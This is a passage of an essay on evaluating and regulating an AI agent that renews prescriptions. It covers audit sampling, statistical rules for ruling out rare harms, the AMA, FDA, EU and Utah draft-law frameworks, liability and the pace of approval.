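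In supervised use, the agent talks to patients and drafts real renewals, and a clinician signs each one. The hospital can now see how patients answer the agent's questions and how often clinicians reject its drafts. Reviewers miss many errors, so to estimate the agent's error rate from the number of rejections, the hospital would need to plant errors in some drafts and count how many the reviewers catch.

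After that, the hospital could let the agent send renewals and audit a sample of its decisions. A random sample gives a fair estimate of the ordinary error rate, while a separate sample of unusual cases is more likely to find dangerous ones. Combining the two samples would make the agent's error rate look higher than it is. The audit should also include patients who received no renewal, because the agent can harm patients by wrongly refusing one.

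### How many cases a rare harm requires

If a harm occurs in a share p of cases, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3 / n

This rule of thumb, used earlier for Utah's trial, gives the upper limit with 95% confidence. The table shows how long a service with 250 renewals a month would take to rule out a given rate.

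| Rate to rule out | Cases needed with no harm | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 year |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10 years |

These are minimum figures. A single harmful case raises the number of cases needed to rule out a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from 3,000 to about 4,700. If the hospital learns of only half the harms, it needs twice as many cases. The cases also have to resemble future ones, so a year of renewals for healthy 50-year-olds would be weak evidence about frail 85-year-olds. And if the vendor replaces the model after eight months, the hospital must start counting again or argue that the earlier evidence still applies.

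Ten years is too long to wait, but a hospital can get a tighter limit from fewer cases by counting errors instead of injuries. In the invented opening example, one in 20 patients with an unsuitable renewal broke a bone. If that figure is right, a hospital that shows fewer than 1 in 500 renewals are unsuitable has also shown that unsuitable renewals cause fractures in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases. To show this, it needs 1,500 renewals without an error, which takes six months.

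The shortcut depends on knowing how often an error leads to injury. Shawon and colleagues note that other researchers are trying to estimate this by simulation. The shortcut also requires reviewers who recognize the errors. If they notice only a third of them, the hospital needs 4,500 renewals. Doctronic's system in Utah, which had 13 safety flags in its first nine months, would not have passed this test.

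### What professional bodies and regulators require

The AMA published a framework for agentic AI in October 2026. *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the framework's principle that agents performing clinical functions must have supporting evidence and keep performing well. The framework's four questions cover which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for it. An automation scope of practice would specify much the same things for a single action.

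A 2026 AMA resolution bases oversight on the risk of harm and the benefit, and treats the level of automation as one factor alongside intended use, evidence and the conditions of deployment. But the association firmly opposes licensing AI as a physician, as the answer "Not AI" in its *Who can be licensed as a physician?* suggests.

US federal law gives more weight to the distinction between advising and acting. Since 2016, it has exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must support a health professional who can independently review the basis for its recommendation, and it must not analyze medical images or signals. In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relaxed its guidance on this exemption for software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. A refill agent that drafts a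 renewal and shows the doctor its reasons might therefore qualify. An agent that sends the renewal by itself would not, because no professional reviews the recommendation. A chatbot that advises patients directly would not qualify either.

It is still unclear how the FDA would regulate a prescribing agent that falls outside the exemption. States decide who may practice medicine and prescribe, so a company could argue that its agent is practicing medicine with the state's permission, but a state waiver cannot remove a federal requirement. The Healthy Technology Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in January 2025, would let an AI system qualify as a prescriber if it had both state authorization and FDA approval, clearance or authorization.

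Two other federal moves could affect what evidence hospitals have and how quickly they adopt agents. Nonalgorithmic reports that from December 28, 2026, certified health record systems will no longer have to disclose how a predictive tool was built and how well it performs. Hospitals writing a safety case may then have to demand that information in their contracts. A draft bill from Senator Bill Cassidy would have Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, test paying for AI that performs a clinical function on its own.

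In the European Union, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally a medical device. Its class depends on how seriously a wrong decision could harm a patient, and most such software must pass an outside assessment before sale. The EU's AI Act classifies AI devices that need this assessment as high-risk and adds duties such as logging and human oversight, though these will not apply to medical devices before August 2027. The Act requires oversight to match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use, so it treats risk and autonomy as separate factors. National law still determines who may prescribe.

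### Who is liable when the clinician does less

When a doctor signs a bad order, an injured patient has an obvious person to sue. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* proposes dividing responsibility by what each party controls. Physicians would answer for their judgment in the individual case, hospitals for local testing and monitoring, and developers for the model's design, updates and known limitations. As the agent takes over decisions, the physician's share should shrink and the hospital's and developer's shares should grow. Muoio (2026), in *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*, reports that the AMA followed its October framework with another on how the parties should share responsibility for AI's decisions, actions and failures.

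Utah's draft law of November 2026 would put a version of this into law. As Nonalgorithmic describes it, the draft has three classes of system. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A directive system acts first, following a written protocol approved in advance, and a provider reviews the action afterward. An integrated autonomous system can diagnose, treat and prescribe without meaningful review. The last two could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, which could not waive malpractice liability.

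With an assistive system, the law would presume that a clinician who relied on a wrong output had met the standard of care, provided nothing in the system could reasonably have revealed the error. A patient could rebut this presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have caught the error. The presumption would not protect hospitals or developers. For systems that act before review, the draft treats whoever controls the system as a health care provider. That includes the developer and anyone with the practical ability to configure or disable the system, and a patient could recover the full amount from any one of them. Nonalgorithmic points out that a hospital that configures the system might be included.

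Under the draft, poor review could change a system's legal class from assistive to autonomous. Review is not meaningful if the clinician is overloaded, rushed or missing key information, or if the output goes ahead unless the clinician objects. A hospital that gives a doctor 300 refills to sign in an hour could therefore make its "assistive" agent legally autonomous and become liable as a provider. This liability gives hospitals a financial reason to staff the review properly.

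The draft would also require every hospital in the state to record each tool's version and class, the patients it is used with, who may act on its output, who is told about failures and who answers legal claims. This record would amount to a short automation scope of practice.

Fear of being sued may also change how clinicians review AI output. Nonalgorithmic describes an experiment in which 652 adults judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. Without AI, 56.3% sided with the patient. When an AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% did, but this fell to 48.8% when they learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. A doctor who knows this has a reason to go along with an AI's warnings even when they seem wrong. For the refill agent, that would mean more unnecessary escalations, which is safer than approving bad renewals but still leaves some patients without tablets.

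In a second experiment, about 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who read the scan only after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. Forming a judgment before seeing the AI's answer may therefore protect doctors in court and could also reduce automation bias, but it takes up time the agent was meant to save.

In Europe, new product liability rules apply from December 9, 2026, and explicitly cover software. A patient harmed by a defective product can claim against its manufacturer without proving negligence. That should help when no clinician made the decision. The patient still has to show that the software was defective and caused the harm, though, and an agent's logs may be the only evidence.

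### Too slow or too fast

Staged approval can delay useful tools. If unreviewed renewals would prevent more missed doses than they cause injuries, every month of extra testing harms someone. The requirements could also favor large hospitals, since a rural clinic with 30 lisinopril renewals a month would need more than four years to collect 1,500. Under Utah's draft law, even a system with an excellent record would depend on a temporary agreement.

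Clinics can usually keep the system under supervision while they gather evidence for full autonomy. Supervised use already gives patients most of the benefit, including evening service and quick answers. The main drawbacks of waiting are the time reviewers spend and the delay before they sign. Small clinics could pool their results if they use the same version of the system and see similar patients. A few weeks of evidence may be enough for actions that are easy to reverse and rarely hurt anyone, such as booking appointments.

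The opposite worry, that regulators grant permission faster than evidence accumulates, seems to me better founded for prescribing. Utah approved further pilots while physicians were still signing every Doctronic renewal. Collecting 1,500 error-free cases for each of Doctronic's 192 drugs would take 288,000 renewals, or more than 90 years at the rate of requests in the first nine months. Even 1,500 for each of the nine drug groups would take over four years. No company will wait 90 years, so regulators have to let evidence about one drug count toward another. They might reasonably do this for two blood-pressure drugs that need the same tests, but they should not do it for a blood thinner and a vitamin, even if the same agent renews both.
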